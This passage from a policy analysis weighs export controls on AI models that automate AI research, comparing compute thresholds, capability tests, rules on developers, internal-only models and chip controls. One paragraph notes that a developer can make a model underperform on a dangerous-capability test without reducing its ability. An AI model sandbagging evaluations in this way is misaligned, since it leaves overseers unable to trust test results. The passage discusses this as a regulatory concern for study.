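An export rule could follow this by holding back a large model's weights until the test is finished. Exports of the video model would then be delayed by a few weeks, whereas the compute rule would require a licence for every sale. Regulators in other fields work this way. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full study only if it does.

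They also think compute is harder to game than test results. With a given training method, a developer that uses fewer operations to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, whereas it can make a model do badly on a test without reducing the model's ability.

The distilled model is the obvious counterexample. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Since then, DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown how far reinforcement learning and distillation can take a model with modest training compute. Heim and Koessler did allow for some of this by suggesting that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin. That would lower the filter from 10^25 to 10^24, low enough to include the distilled model, but it would also include many more models that cannot do research, each needing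 at least a quick test.

### Compute as the main trigger

Some advocates of compute thresholds would give tests a much smaller role. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that tests for dangerous abilities can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They want governments to be able to halt very large training runs worldwide, and a test of the finished model would come too late for that.

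Some evidence supports the worry about surprises. Pistillo and colleagues point out that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Other researchers think such jumps partly reflect how testers mark the answers, since a model gets no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Either way, someone relying on an earlier test would have been surprised.

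The argument is weaker for an export control aimed at automated research, because the government has already named the ability it is worried about and a finished model can be tested before the company sells it. The distilled model, which learned from a much larger one, could also have unknown dangers, yet the compute rule would allow the company to export its weights. A low operation count is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, even though a high count is a reason to be careful.

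Al Ramiah and colleagues use tests to adjust the compute threshold. Officials can lower it when a model reaches a given level of performance with fewer operations than before. Suppose the distilled model matched the broad test scores of an earlier model trained with 10^26 operations. Lowering the threshold in proportion would take it from 10^26 to 4 × 10^24. It would then cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B if Meta had kept the weights private, even though newer models easily outperform that 2024 model. One efficient model would have brought many old, inefficient ones under control. BIS avoided this in 2025 by writing a limit that could only rise.

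### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should focus on AI companies rather than on either measure of their models. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office. They compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a safe product can become risky overnight. Drug regulators can concentrate on the product because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. The older model is more like a bank's product, since its score more than doubled with new tools.

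Automated research would worsen an existing problem with compute thresholds. Suppose a large model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a small model that falls below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the small model should be controlled because the large one is, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. They would face the same question again if the small model discovered another design.

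They object that ability thresholds give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new legal duties. The public currently depends on companies to look. This objection applies strongly to the ability rule, under which an exporter that never runs a serious test may never learn that it needs a licence. The developer rule avoids most of the problem because a company has to submit its models for testing whether or not it suspects they are dangerous.

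A company could try to get under $1 billion by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that with so few frontier developers this would be easy to spot. They accept that regulating large developers might not be enough if dangerous models from small companies became common, and they admit they have no very good answer for those companies.

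For domestic safety law that gap may be tolerable, because the largest companies will probably meet new dangers first. It is more serious for export control, as it is with the revenue tests in the state laws, because the developer's size makes no difference to a foreign buyer. Officials can use the spending figure to decide which developers to test, but it is little help in deciding which of their models to restrict.

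### Research that never leaves the company

The internal model has the highest score, and all four rules would require a licence to transfer it, but its developer has no plans to do so. The company can use thousands of copies in an American data centre to work on designing the next model without exporting anything. The acceleration that a research-ability threshold is supposed to address could therefore happen without a licence.

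Export law applies within the company when foreign staff are given the weights, because that is a deemed export. Most employees only send requests to the model and never handle the weights. On the view BIS took of remote software in its earlier advisory opinions, these employees receive no controlled technology. For foreign staff who do handle the weights, BIS could require individual licences, which might stop a project until they arrived. If it instead exempted regular employees, as the 2025 control mostly did, the rule would have almost no effect on the internal model.

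A compromise would exempt foreign employees only at companies that protect their weights to a stated standard, much as the 2025 control made security a condition for exempt shipments. IFP says AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. It cites RAND's estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million at full scale. That is less than 2% of what the internal model's developer spends on research in a year. But a company could avoid the condition by giving only Americans access to the weights, so a law requiring the security directly would be more reliable.

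Automated research also produces new training methods, which none of the four rules mentions. A method might fit in a few pages, and a departing employee could memorize it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the theft of such a secret as an example of a danger that rules about models can't address. They add that a government might give such secrets away by trying to describe dangerous algorithms in a regulation.

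The argument about transfers is limited because models do not always stay inside the company. Developers put weights in data centres abroad, and they often sell access to a model, or a closely related one, some months after their own researchers start using it. An export rule then determines which foreigners get an automated researcher and how soon. It cannot control how fast the developer's own research moves, and it may even be counterproductive. If the company needs a licence to sell the internal model abroad but not to use it for research, it has one more reason to keep it for research.

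### Chips for experiments

A foreign laboratory that obtained the internal model's weights would still need chips, both to run the model and to do research with it. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and an automated researcher has to do the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model, and only 10% into final training runs. A compute threshold for models mostly counts that 10%, whereas chip controls restrict the compute available for both.

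How much a shortage of chips would hold back automated research depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is

R = √(L × E)

where L is the amount of research labour and E the compute for experiments. A laboratory with human researchers and a tenth of its rival's chips produces √0.1, or about 32%, as much as the rival. Once research is automated, the labour runs on chips too. With a tenth of the chips, the laboratory has a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the experiments, and it produces only 10% as much. On this formula, automation would increase the value of America's roughly tenfold lead over China in computing power.

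Giving labour and compute equal weight is a guess, but it produces a result close to that of METR (2026). In a July note on Anthropic, METR suggested that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, because research depends on compute as well as labour. For the same productivity gain, the formula multiplies progress by √3.5, or about 1.9.

Direct evidence is thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour, but its two versions give conflicting results. In the baseline, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a laboratory full of automated researchers could get far with few chips. In the other version, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, labour and compute are needed in almost fixed proportions, so more researchers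 achieve little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not help to settle the question, because it models only the compute that runs the automated researchers and leaves experiments to later work.

The answer depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they do, a laboratory can test hundreds of ideas with little compute and run only the best at large scale. One task in METR's RE-Bench requires this kind of prediction, so testers could learn something about how well models do research with few chips.

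Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. They find that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For progress to sustain itself, that increase must make research at least 1% more productive, which works out to about 15% per point (1 / 0.065). They put the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Each 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%, and progress would slow if chips and staff stopped growing. The estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and they think the gain per point has been rising. For now, the estimate supports the view that chips still matter a great deal.

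Small models weaken the chip argument somewhat. Suppose the distilled model uses 20 billion parameters per token and the internal model uses 400 billion. The same chips could then run 20 times as many copies of the distilled model. A laboratory short of chips could therefore use the distilled model best, and that is also the model a compute threshold is most likely to miss. The laboratory's experiments would still need as much compute as anyone else's.

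Chip controls also don't fully cut off China's access to computing power. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Their lead in usable computing power is much smaller, because China has gained access to chips through approved sales, smuggling, front companies and foreign cloud services. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The Hudson Institute is more optimistic about the controls. It estimates that Nvidia's best chips have five to eight times the power of Huawei's, says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, and expects it to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run. Both views can be right, because China could keep making progress and still fall further behind.

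Chip controls could let officials reach the foreign model, which none of the four rules does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part in a system of oversight for frontier models. BIS could write such a condition into its chip licences, requiring foreign buyers to let officials test any large model before publishing its weights. A developer in a friendly country might agree, but a Chinese company that could get enough chips from Huawei, or rent them elsewhere, would have little reason to.
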